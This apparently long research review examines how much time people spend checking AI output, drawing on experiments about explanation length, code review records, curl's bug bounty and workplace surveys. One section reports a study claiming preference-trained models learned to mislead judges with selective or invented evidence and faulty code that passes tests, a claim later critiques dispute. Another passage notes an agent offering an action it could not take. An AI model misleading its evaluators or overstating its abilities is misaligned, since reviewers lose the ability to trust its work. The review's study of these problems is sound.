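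Of the 301 participants, 179 saw explanations at three lengths. The shortest gave only the answer and a level of confidence, as in "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", and had a median of nine words. For the middle length, the researchers prompted the model to use as few words as possible, and the medians were between 24 and 34 words. For the longest, they gave no instruction about length, and the medians were between 64 and 115. Each length had versions worded as sure, somewhat sure and not sure. Each person judged 40 answers and saw only one version of each.

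People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in the nine-word versions. To test whether this confidence was justified, Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a person rated a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5, and people averaged 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word versions. The statistical analysis moderately favoured no real difference between the two. At 240 words a minute, a long explanation of 115 words takes about 29 seconds to read, and a nine-word version takes about two. The extra 27 seconds would have left a reader more confident but no better at spotting a wrong answer.

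The scores were probably low at every length because the experimenters varied how sure the model sounded without regard to how likely it was to be right. Participants relied on that wording, so it often misled them. Those who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored slightly better, at about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities, which participants did not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. When the researchers kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched those probabilities, people's scores improved. Yet the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested tended to give lower scores to expressions of doubt.

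Most participants knew too little to check an explanation. On the multiple-choice questions, their final answer matched the model's 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better in this experiment, although a physicist might well find the mistake in a long explanation of a physics problem. People may also want an explanation to learn from, and a test of their confidence doesn't measure learning.

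### What explanations and sources change

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied both what people do with an answer and how confident they feel. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, with answers from "Theta", a fictional assistant whose replies the researchers had prepared using replies from real assistants. Theta was right on half of the questions. Its answer came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

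| What came with Theta's answer | People correct when Theta was right | People correct when Theta was wrong | Minutes per question (Theta right / wrong) | Wanted to ask a follow-up (Theta right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 1.05 / 0.89 | 71% / 65% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 1.08 / 1.05 | 28% / 28% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 1.24 / 1.39 | 34% / 47% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 1.30 / 1.44 | 13% / 26% |

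Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Without an explanation, people accepted 67% of its right answers and 78% of its wrong ones. With one, they accepted 78% and 83%. They accepted wrong answers so readily because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Sources were more useful, because they increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. With sources, people took about 11 seconds longer when Theta was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong.

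Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When people did click, they spent about a minute longer on the question. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got 37% right, compared with 24% when they had links but ignored them. People who click may be more careful to begin with, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the links. The links also led to real and mostly accurate pages, which isn't true of every assistant's citations.

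Reading an explanation seems to have taken little time. One of Theta's explanations, about the share of South Americans who live in Brazil, has 81 words and would take about 20 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. But explanations added an average of only about two seconds per question when Theta was right and ten when it was wrong, and neither difference was statistically clear. People may have skimmed the explanations. They may also have saved time on follow-up questions, since people with explanations wrote far fewer of them and the time spent writing them was counted.

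Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, which gave readers a way to catch the error. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. A bare "yes" would have given readers no figures to compare. People answered correctly 30% of the time when a wrong explanation contradicted itself and 17% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance on only three questions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

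The harm from explanations also has to be weighed against their benefits. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that current assistants are right much more than half the time. The figures in the table imply that, if people reacted the same way to an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would answer 72% of questions correctly with explanations and 63% without. With explanations, they would also accept slightly more of the assistant's mistakes. Whether explanations are worth including depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so they may be fine for trivia but a bad idea for drug doses.

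### Saving time on checking

An explanation can save a lot of time when it replaces other reading. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to decide whether claims were true or false. The claims were hard because they were written to fool fact-checkers. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation ChatGPT had written from those passages, or both. A fifth group saw two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

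People took 2.53 minutes per claim with the passages and 1.01 minutes with ChatGPT's explanation. Their overall accuracy was almost the same, at 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation, compared with 59% for people who saw only the claim. The ten passages averaged 188 words each and would have taken nearly eight minutes to read in full at 240 words a minute, so people clearly skimmed them, with help from highlighted keywords.

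The overall figures hide a large difference in which claims people got wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

(The last column covers the same claims in every row, whether or not people saw the wrong explanation.)

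When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so there was little sign that the wrong ones prompted extra checking. Those who reached the right verdict despite a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself, as in the experiment with Theta.

ChatGPT's explanations were right for 78% of the claims. Over 100 such claims, the accuracies in the table imply that people reading explanations would make about 24 mistakes and people reading passages about 27. The explanation readers would finish two and a half hours sooner. However, about 14 of their mistakes would come from accepting ChatGPT's wrong explanations, while passage readers would make about 10 mistakes on those same claims.

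People given both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than with the passages alone, and were not significantly more accurate than people given only one of them. When ChatGPT argued both sides, people trusted wrong explanations less. But this also lowered their accuracy by 14 percentage points on claims where ChatGPT's single explanation would have been right, because ChatGPT could argue convincingly for a false claim. Each group had only 16 people, and the explanations came from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, so these effect sizes may not carry over to newer assistants.

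### When more text helped

Very short answers can also make mistakes harder to spot. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, had 24 working professionals judge 15 pieces of reasoning by GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, about questions from a critical-thinking test. In seven of them, the researchers had changed the conclusion to a wrong one and left the reasoning alone. The texts ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them afterwards into short, medium and long. When the conclusion was wrong, people noticed 25% of the time with short texts, 54% with medium ones and 31% with long ones. When it was right, they accepted it 72%, 81% and 80% of the time.

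One explanation is that a short text gives too little reasoning to compare with the conclusion, and a long one gives more than people care to follow. Another is that the questions in the medium group were easier, since each question came with only one text. With seven wrong texts spread over three groups, each group would have had only two or three on average. The 95% interval ran from 13% to 42% for short texts and from 36% to 71% for medium ones. The result justifies a larger experiment in which every question appears at every length, but it doesn't establish that medium answers are best. Even the longest texts were shorter than many answers people get from assistants.

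A longer first answer can also make a follow-up question unnecessary. In the experiment with Theta, 71% of people who got only a correct answer wanted to ask a follow-up, compared with 28% of those who also got an explanation. Each follow-up takes time to write and produces another reply to read. An 81-word explanation may therefore take a reader less time overall than a one-sentence answer, even though it would do worse on a count of surplus characters. Participants never received replies to their follow-ups, so the experiment didn't measure how much time an explanation saves.

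Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?*, gave 24 people one chatbot that answered immediately and another that first asked up to three, five or seven clarifying questions. For topics that invite discussion, such as whether any bad situation can turn out well, average satisfaction out of 5 was 3.64 after an immediate answer, 3.44 after three questions, 3.57 after five and 4.33 after seven. For straightforward requests, people were slightly more satisfied with the immediate answer, at 4.36 against 4.17 after seven questions.

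The difference on discussion topics barely reached statistical significance, and the group with seven questions had only 12 conversations on those topics. Outside raters who later read the conversations saw no drastic differences in quality. Still, the participants had already spent the time when they gave their ratings, and some mentioned the time in their comments. One preferred the direct chatbot when in a rush and the other chatbot when there was time to talk. In the notation of the earlier sections, this person's w changed with the occasion.

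Explanations can also help people learn where an assistant goes wrong. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), participants saw a language model's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one. They predicted more accurately after reading the model's explanation. Hong and Roth didn't vary the length of the explanations. When they used other language models to make the predictions, step-by-step reasoning helped about as much as a justification written after the answer.

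### Whether preference training makes mistakes harder to find

All of these experiments start with finished answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether preference training itself makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained small language models to answer questions about a long passage and to write programs. People judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question about a passage and ten minutes for each program.

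People approved more of the model's answers after it was trained, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. For the passage questions, the share of answers that people misjudged rose from 43% to 59% with one reward model and from 41% to 48% with another. For programs, it rose from 31% to 46%. In their comments, people described arguments that relied on selective or invented evidence. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and some of the faulty ones passed every test the checkers wrote.

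The three-minute time limit matters a great deal because people had to judge an argument about a text when they could read only about a fifth of it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, and someone reading at 240 words a minute gets through 720 words in that time. Many real readers are in a similar position because they ask an assistant about a document to avoid reading it. But the result is little evidence about readers who have time to check properly.

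Later work casts serious doubt on the finding. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the original code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. They fixed the bugs in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. In an online post with the same title, they add that they don't dispute the general idea that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

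The criticism concerns how Wen and colleagues trained the models, not how people judged the answers. The experiment is still some evidence that people can find one set of answers much harder to check than another that is about equally accurate, but it is no longer good evidence that ordinary preference training makes answers harder to check. Even before the training in the experiment, people working under a time limit misjudged between 31% and 43% of the answers they saw.

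### Reviewing and correcting code

Programmers have to check AI output before using it, so their working time is a more realistic measure than a quiz. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation METR, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers completed 246 tasks, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. Tasks took about 20% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and still believed afterwards that it had saved them time.

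That 20% is a net figure that includes the time developers spent writing requests and reading and correcting the code that came back, minus the typing and thinking time the tools saved, so it doesn't measure review time alone. Many of the projects had strict style rules, and developers had to fix AI code that didn't follow them. The developers' mistaken estimates do suggest that people are poor at noticing this kind of extra time as they spend it, which is a reason for caution about surveys that ask how much time AI saves.

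The tools date from early 2025, so the result may not hold for newer ones. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a larger follow-up that began in August 2025 and gave an unreliable signal. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that many developers wouldn't join the comparison group because they had become unwilling to work without AI. He also warns against citing the follow-up as proof of an 18% speed-up, as some people have done. The follow-up doesn't show whether reviewing AI code has become quicker.

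### How the laboratory differs from ordinary reading

Asking participants whether an answer is correct reminds them to doubt it. People using an assistant at home get no such reminder, so they may check less than these experiments suggest. But they can also look things up, ask someone else or try the advice. Steyvers and colleagues told participants not to look up the answers to trivia questions, and Kim and colleagues did not allow searches beyond the links they supplied.

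The setting can change how much people check. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people over video as they used ChatGPT and talked through what they were doing. They opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. Being watched may have made them more careful, but the settings also differed in other ways. The people on video could ask ChatGPT for sources and were asking it several questions in a row.

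The fixed fee in both of these online experiments also gave participants a reason to read quickly that was unrelated to why someone would want the answer. Someone choosing a medicine may read slowly because the decision matters, while someone settling a bet may stop at the first line.

Experimenters also tend to keep texts short, which removes some of the effort they might want to measure. In early trials for *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), researchers found that long texts could turn a comprehension test into a search task, because participants who could keep the text open looked for each answer instead of reading for understanding. The researchers therefore shortened the texts. But for someone reading a long answer from an assistant, searching for the relevant part is much of the work.

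None of the experiments compared a brief answer with a padded one with the same facts while also timing people and testing what they could do afterwards. Steyvers and colleagues varied length most directly, but their longer versions added reasons as well as words, and they reported confidence and accuracy, not reading time. *HARP* (2026), which presents a platform for experiments with live assistants, outlines a study that would come closer. Each participant would work on a product document with an assistant that gives short, medium or long replies, in either technical or plain language. The researchers would use the platform to record pauses and typing, ask about mental load, and test comprehension and recall. They would also need to keep the facts the same at every length, and as of July 2026 they had not started collecting data.

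## Records of review work where AI output is already in use

Before new code becomes part of a shared project, someone other than its author usually has to approve it. The author submits a pull request, which describes the proposed change and lists the lines to be added, removed or altered. In a code review, another person examines the change and can comment on particular lines, ask for corrections or approve it. Someone then merges the change into the project. Sites such as GitHub record who took each step and when, so researchers can compare reviews from before and after AI tools arrived. Forwarding an AI-written report to a colleague leaves no such record, so software is the best-documented case of AI output creating work for someone else.

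The records don't show how long anyone spent reading, so a change approved after an hour of study has the same entry as one approved after a glance.

### A company that doubled its merged requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company would measure progress by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

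The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. The announcement itself changed little, but developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more.

Over the same period, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of human reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many requests per reviewer. The company handled the increase mainly by relying less on human reviewers.

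| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These shares understate the change because the total number of requests also grew. For every 100 requests before, there were 310 by the end. Requests with a written human comment therefore rose from 39 to about 65, those that people approved without comment from 50 to about 155, and those without any human review from 11 to about 99. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so on average each person commented on roughly as many requests as before and silently approved about twice as many. Records for individual reviewers show the same pattern. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, while silent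 approvals roughly doubled.

Reviewers handled much of the extra work by scrutinizing it less rather than doing twice as much careful reviewing. However, a reviewer can also approve work without comment after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong.

Review also slowed for the requests that still got written comments. Before the surge, nine in ten of these were finished within about 63 hours of the first commit (the first saved work). That time peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The time for all requests recovered sooner because more of them got no written comments.

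Reverts, which are requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all requests, whereas one would expect them to rise if the missing scrutiny had let many more serious mistakes through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written request with a bug fix than with a new feature, after allowing for how often they did each anyway. Much of the earlier reviewing may have caught little, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people now missed. He and his colleagues rule out neither explanation, and they caution that many defects never lead to a revert and that reverts don't measure how hard the code will be to maintain. Reviewing also teaches people how the code works, and a company can lose that knowledge long before the loss leads to a revert.

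### What the count left out

Like a preference reward, the company's target left out the time spent reading. Each merged request added one to the count, and the developer who opened it got the credit, whether the reviewer spent an hour on it or a few seconds. In the notation of the earlier sections, the count gave some credit for the benefit B but deducted nothing for w·T. It could even favour superficial review, because a quick approval gets a request merged sooner.

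The count was still a reasonable guide to output. Developers could have met the target by splitting work into smaller pieces, but the median request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. New features and bug fixes also grew faster than the total. Developers do not seem to have gamed the target, but it still did not measure the effort required of reviewers.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's spending on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold, so the tool's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. He and colleagues point out that this cost excludes engineers' and reviewers' time.

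The parallel with preference training is limited. The company kept review records, and its managers could have set a second target for how many requests people reviewed and how thoroughly. A developer who trains a model on preference labels has no comparable record of what happened to the eventual readers. Reviewers can also skim when their load grows, while a reward model gives the same score however busy the reader is.

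### Longer discussions and thinner review

Records from public projects are more mixed. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests from coding agents, which are AI systems that write and submit code with little human help. Of 33,596 such requests in popular GitHub projects, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other AI agents, and 16% had at least one review from a person. The researchers counted a request as unreviewed if nobody left a comment, so the 61% includes any requests that people approved without commenting.

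The 61% also says little about how people treat AI-written code in particular, since many projects review human-written code lightly too. In projects that had both kinds, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones. What they wrote was different. About 26% of human comments on the agents' requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with 1.6% on human-written requests. After setting aside these instructions and other commands to automated tools, the totals work out at 0.43 human comments per agent request and 0.74 per human-written one. (Even these include brief remarks such as "thanks", and the comparison doesn't adjust for the size of the change.)

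*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) seems to point the other way. It examines 278,790 discussions of particular lines of code in 300 projects and reports that human reviewers go through 11.8% more rounds of discussion when the code is AI-written. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of how reviewers handle requests to review such code, repeats the figure.

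A "round" is one comment in a discussion. Discussions that a person started about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so 11.8% more is about 1.97, or roughly one extra comment for every five discussions. The count includes replies from the code's author, which for AI-written code is often an agent that answers whatever the reviewer says. Only 6,519 of the discussions were between people and agents about the agents' code. The longest of these that Zhong and colleagues print has 16 turns. In it, an agent offers to open a separate pull request and then says that it can't, and the reviewer ends by asking it to disclose this before making such offers.

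Longer discussions are compatible with thinner review because Zhong and colleagues counted only code that somebody had commented on. Suppose that reviewers start discussions on 50 of 100 human-written requests and 30 of 100 AI-written ones. At the average lengths above, the human-written requests collect 88 comments and the AI-written ones 59. Each discussion of AI-written code is longer, but the code gets a third fewer comments overall. (The 50 and 30 are made up for illustration.)

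The number of comments people leave also varies greatly by agent. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), people left an average of 1.31 comments on each request from GitHub's Copilot and 0.05 on each one from OpenAI's Codex. An average over all agents therefore depends heavily on which ones a study includes.

Records from a single company can also show both patterns. A study by He and colleagues compared AI-written requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written requests received about 9% more human comments and were just as likely to have a human reviewer. But both kinds received less human review than requests had before the surge.

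Somebody also has to read what AI reviewers write. Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 specific code changes AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions. In a sample of rejected AI suggestions that had received a reply, about 29% were wrong, and another 16% were unnecessary or dealt with something the code already handled. On a standard readability scale from 0 to 100, where higher means easier, the AI reviewers' comments averaged about 43 and the human reviewers' between 67 and 73. A company that replaces human review with automated review may therefore move some of the reading from reviewers back to the people who wrote the code. The review discussions studied end in November 2025, so newer AI reviewers may do better.

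### The curl project's bug bounty

A project that accepts submissions from strangers doesn't control how much AI output it receives. Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, used in phones, cars and televisions around the world. From April 2019, the project paid bug bounties to people who reported genuine security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and a lead developer, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the bounties totaled more than $100,000 and led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

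The share of security reports to curl that described real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% from 2025. The team therefore went from reading about seven reports for each real flaw to reading more than twenty. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, told the analyst firm RedMonk in *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop* that a worthless AI report took its sender no effort but gave the team a couple of hours of work. If every report took two hours, the work per real flaw would have risen from about 13 hours to more than 40.

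According to Open Source Security's *curl vs ai with daniel stenberg* (2025), bad reports from people are mostly a few lines long, whereas the AI-written ones were long and slow to disprove. One of the AI-written reports included debugging information for functions that don't exist.

Obviously worthless AI reports can't account for the whole decline. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that they made up about 20% of that year's submissions. Removing that fifth, all of them false, would raise a 5% success rate only to 6.25%. He says the remaining reports had also become worse, and suspects that AI had misled the people who wrote them in ways that were harder to see. He acknowledges that researchers may already have found the easier flaws.

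The curl project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Stenberg gave three reasons: worthless AI reports, worse reports from people, and reporters who seemed keener to prove a flaw than to help fix it. Curl was unusual, because reports to comparable projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had stayed flat or declined slightly.

Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April 2026 worthless AI reports were no longer a problem. The share of reports that were real had returned to about 15 or 16%, but reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. Ending the bounty may have helped, but the project had also changed reporting platforms twice, and AI tools had improved.

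The curl team's workload grew anyway. In *The pressure* (2026), written in May, Stenberg says that curl was receiving more than one report a day and that he was working more than ever. At two hours each, assessing the reports alone would take at least 14 hours a week. A genuine flaw then needs a fix, an investigation of when it entered the code, and a public explanation. According to Pinggy's company blog post *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026), the team planned to stop taking security reports from 1 July to 3 August.

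This extra work benefits curl's users, because each genuine report leads to a fix. But in a later post, "ignore the slop", Stenberg complains that the reports, though typically accurate, now run to hundreds of lines each and often repeat themselves. He says that in a good report, a person first explains the problem briefly and then attaches the full version. This would save the team time without removing any evidence, much like putting the useful fact at the start of an answer. This is one maintainer's account, but it separates excess length from error, which the pull request figures can't do.

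Pull requests have been less of a problem for curl, because about 200 automated checks run on each one before anyone needs to spend time on it. Stenberg also values AI reviewers more than one might expect from Zhong and colleagues' adoption figures. He says they often find another problem or two after people have stopped finding any, and that most of what they find is worth fixing.

### Volume and other explanations

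Reviewers would have more to do if programmers became faster, whether or not AI wrote the code. At the company, human review fell as the number of requests tripled, and AI-written requests were no less likely to be reviewed by a person than others from the same author and month. This suggests volume was the main reason for the decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports similar evidence from public AI projects. People reviewed AI-written requests less often, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors may account for it.

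At the company, AI-written requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision than other requests by the same author in the same month, even after adjusting for size. This could mean AI-written code is harder to check. But developers may also have given the AI harder tasks, and the measured time includes time the requests spent waiting.

Unlike METR's trial, these records come from work where nobody randomly assigned AI use. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output, but their estimates of the average gain from adopting AI range from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. Not all of these estimates are statistically clear. Their figures on review are only trends at one company, which gave its staff AI tools without spending limits and may not be typical. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* adds that repository records show little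 about why reviewers put off a request or how they decide whether it is worth their effort.

The records also don't show whether preference training caused any of the burden. None of these studies compared code from the same model before and after such training, and model developers may also train coding models by rewarding code that passes its tests. A larger code change could come from either kind of training, from the task, or from a programmer who asked for more.

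A company could separate the effect of how agents write from the effect of how many requests they send by randomly assigning reviewers requests from two versions of the same agent. One version would write as usual, and the other would make the smallest change that works and describe it briefly. Each reviewer would receive the same number of requests for the same tasks, some with a known error planted in them. If reviewers spent less time on the brief version and caught as many errors, the usual version's extra text and code would be adding to review time without helping them catch more. To test whether preference training was responsible, the company would have to repeat the comparison on a model from before and after that training.

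## What people who receive AI output say it costs them

Review logs don't record whether a reader resented an hour of checking or stopped trusting the sender. In July and August 2026, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked people about such reactions in a survey for *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*. They invited 20,000 Microsoft employees, sampled at random across roles, regions and levels of experience, and kept 1,534 usable responses. Most of the survey was about the qualities of a good co-worker, human or AI, but an optional question covered good and bad practice "when a coworker uses AI on work that reaches you".

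In 187 (18.9%) of the 991 answers the researchers could classify, people described AI as moving work to the recipient instead of removing it. Two researchers approved a list of themes, and three language models then matched answers to them. A match counted only if at least two models agreed.

That 18.9% doesn't measure how many people have had this happen to them, because respondents weren't asked about that. The 187 may include people who were stating a general principle, and they leave out anyone who gets unchecked AI text every day but wrote about confidentiality instead. A much larger group, 630 people (63.6%), wrote that senders should read and check AI output before passing it on, and some of them had presumably received unchecked work.

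### What the recipients complain about

One respondent, complaining about the volume of AI output, called it disrespectful when a document takes the recipient more work to understand than it took the sender to create. Others asked a colleague a question and got an AI answer they could have obtained themselves. In one case, a colleague used AI to summarise a document and then asked its author whether the summary was correct.

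Recipients also complain about claims that nobody has checked. One described broken links and unvetted assumptions, and another described polished drafts whose confident tone hid that nobody had checked them. If a report contains ten figures and the sender says which eight are verified, the recipient can concentrate on the other two. Otherwise, the recipient has to check all ten or trust them all. Only 48 people (4.8%) asked senders to specify what they had checked, but it is one of the easier remedies in the survey, since it adds a line or two to the document.

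A general warning, even an honest one, doesn't help in the same way because it doesn't narrow down what to check. Fourteen people (1.4%) objected to AI-generated material that arrived with a request to verify it, and one compared this to having the sender's work subcontracted to them. Respondents were more forgiving of rough work when the sender explained what it was for and what they would check next.

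Some recipients, 149 people (15%), looked for clues that a person had read the text, and 76 of them treated stock phrases or formatting as signs that nobody had. Such clues are unreliable because a careful sender may leave them in and a careless one may remove them. A worker interviewed for *The Fabricated Front* (2026) described cutting filler from AI-written reports, replacing unnatural words and perhaps adding a grammatical mistake so that colleagues would know a human was involved. Cutting the filler saves the colleagues time, but adding a mistake only makes the report look as if someone took care over it.

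About 70% of the people in the Microsoft survey used AI several times a day, so these aren't mainly complaints from people who avoid it. Fifty of those who answered the question (5%) saw no need for special disclosure, or thought the real lapse was failing to use AI. Only about one in ten people invited returned the survey, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

### The workslop survey

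The best-known figures on time lost come from a September 2025 survey on "workslop" by the Stanford Social Media Lab and BetterUp, a company that sells workplace coaching. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* defines the term as AI-generated work that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to advance a task. BetterUp says the online survey covered 1,150 full-time US desk workers.

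Forty percent of respondents said they had received workslop in the past month. They estimated that each incident took 1 hour 56 minutes of their time and that workslop made up 15.4% of the work they received. Fifty-three percent admitted sending some themselves. According to Fortune (2025), just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level, while 18% of respondents had received it from people who reported to them and 16% from people above them. Entrepreneur's *AI-Generated Workslop Is a $9 Million Productivity Problem, Say Stanford Researchers* adds that 53% were annoyed to receive it and 22% were offended.

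To report workslop, a recipient has to decide both that a colleague used AI and that the work is poor. Recipients can be wrong about the AI use, and these reports exclude good AI-assisted work. The survey is therefore better evidence of how people react to work they judge to be bad than of how AI affects workplace output overall.

The researchers used the reported time and salaries to calculate a cost of $186 a month for each affected employee. For a company of 10,000 people where 40% are affected, that is about $8.9 million a year, close to the $9 million given in BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*.

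Those totals include time that recipients would have spent anyway. AB magazine quotes a presenter of the research as saying that the nearly two hours is only about 20 minutes more than recipients would have spent if the sender hadn't used AI. On that basis, the extra cost is roughly a sixth of the published figure, or about $32 a month per affected employee and $1.5 million a year for the company. This smaller figure still leaves out any time the sender saved, and it relies on a guess about how long recipients would have spent on the same work if a person had written it.

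BetterUp has a commercial interest in persuading employers that they have an expensive problem with how people work together, so independent evidence would be valuable even if its figures are right. Choudhuri and colleagues cite slightly different figures for US desk workers, with 38% affected and 3.4 hours lost a month. At about $55 an hour, 3.4 hours would cost $186, so these numbers may come from the same research and can't be treated as a replication.

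*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) describes a survey of 412 people at one company that used a more neutral question. Respondents reported whether they had handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated, and how much time they had lost as a result. They didn't have to call the material bad to report it. In the same questionnaire, they reported how many hours they had saved or lost by using AI tools that week, so the company could compare senders' savings with recipients' losses.

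Both sides of that comparison would still be estimates from memory. The developers in METR's trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Someone who is angry with a colleague could just as easily overstate the time lost. Surveys can identify what bothers people and how they respond, but measuring the time lost accurately requires timing the work.

### The person who asks and the person who reads

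One person Choudhuri and colleagues interviewed asked an AI tool for a summary and got "a totally new 9-page document". This person at least knew what they had asked for and could request something shorter or use a different tool. A preference label may still not reflect this burden, but a developer could learn about it by asking users to rate an answer after they have used it.

Suppose someone forwards a nine-page document to eight colleagues without reading it. At 500 words a page and 240 words a minute, each colleague needs about 19 minutes to read it, compared with about 4 minutes for a two-page version. The extra seven pages take the eight of them nearly two hours in total. The sender, who reads neither version, may prefer the longer one because it looks like more work.

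The full value of the document is then

U(y) = B(y) − wₛ·Tₛ(y) − Σ wᵢ·Tᵢ(y)

Here B is the benefit to everyone involved, Tₛ is the time the sender spends on the document, and wₛ is what that time is worth. The sum adds up the value of the time each recipient spends on it. A sender who rates the document, even one who knows exactly what their own time is worth, will account for Tₛ but has no reason to account for the sum. Better feedback from users could therefore fix the unwanted nine-page summary without fixing the forwarded document. It could even make things worse for recipients if users reward an assistant for making their work look substantial to other people.

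A developer would need feedback from recipients to include their time in the reward, but recipients never saw the prompt or any alternative answer. They may not know which assistant produced the text, and the developer usually has no way to reach them.

Like the review records, these surveys can't show how much of the burden comes from preference training. A sender may have asked the assistant for nine pages, or may have pasted in an answer of its default length. In the second case the sender passes on any length bias from training, but the recipient can't tell which happened.

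### What code reviewers say

Code reviewers receive AI output when they have to judge AI-written changes that someone else requested. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. The researchers recruited them from public software projects and through LinkedIn, so the sample doesn't represent programmers in general. Of the respondents, 77.8% said they had more to review since AI-written pull requests became common.

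"Reviewability debt" is the paper's term for the work that a poorly prepared change leaves to its reviewer. A correct change can still create this debt if the reviewer has to work out what the change is for, how to test it and who will maintain it.

Reviewers pass some of the burden back to the author by making them wait. Nearly two-thirds (64.9%) were more likely to postpone or skip an AI-written request if its description was vague or generic, and 51% if the change was very large and not divided into parts. Some reviewers had also stopped writing long educational comments on what looked like unedited AI output, so a newcomer who wrote the code by hand but whose description sounds generic could lose that teaching too.

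In about a quarter of the substantive answers on communication, respondents reported no change, or efficient reviews, when a trusted person took responsibility for the AI's work. One respondent said some AI-assisted requests from experienced developers were very well prepared. So the reviewer's burden depends a good deal on what the sender does before submitting the code.

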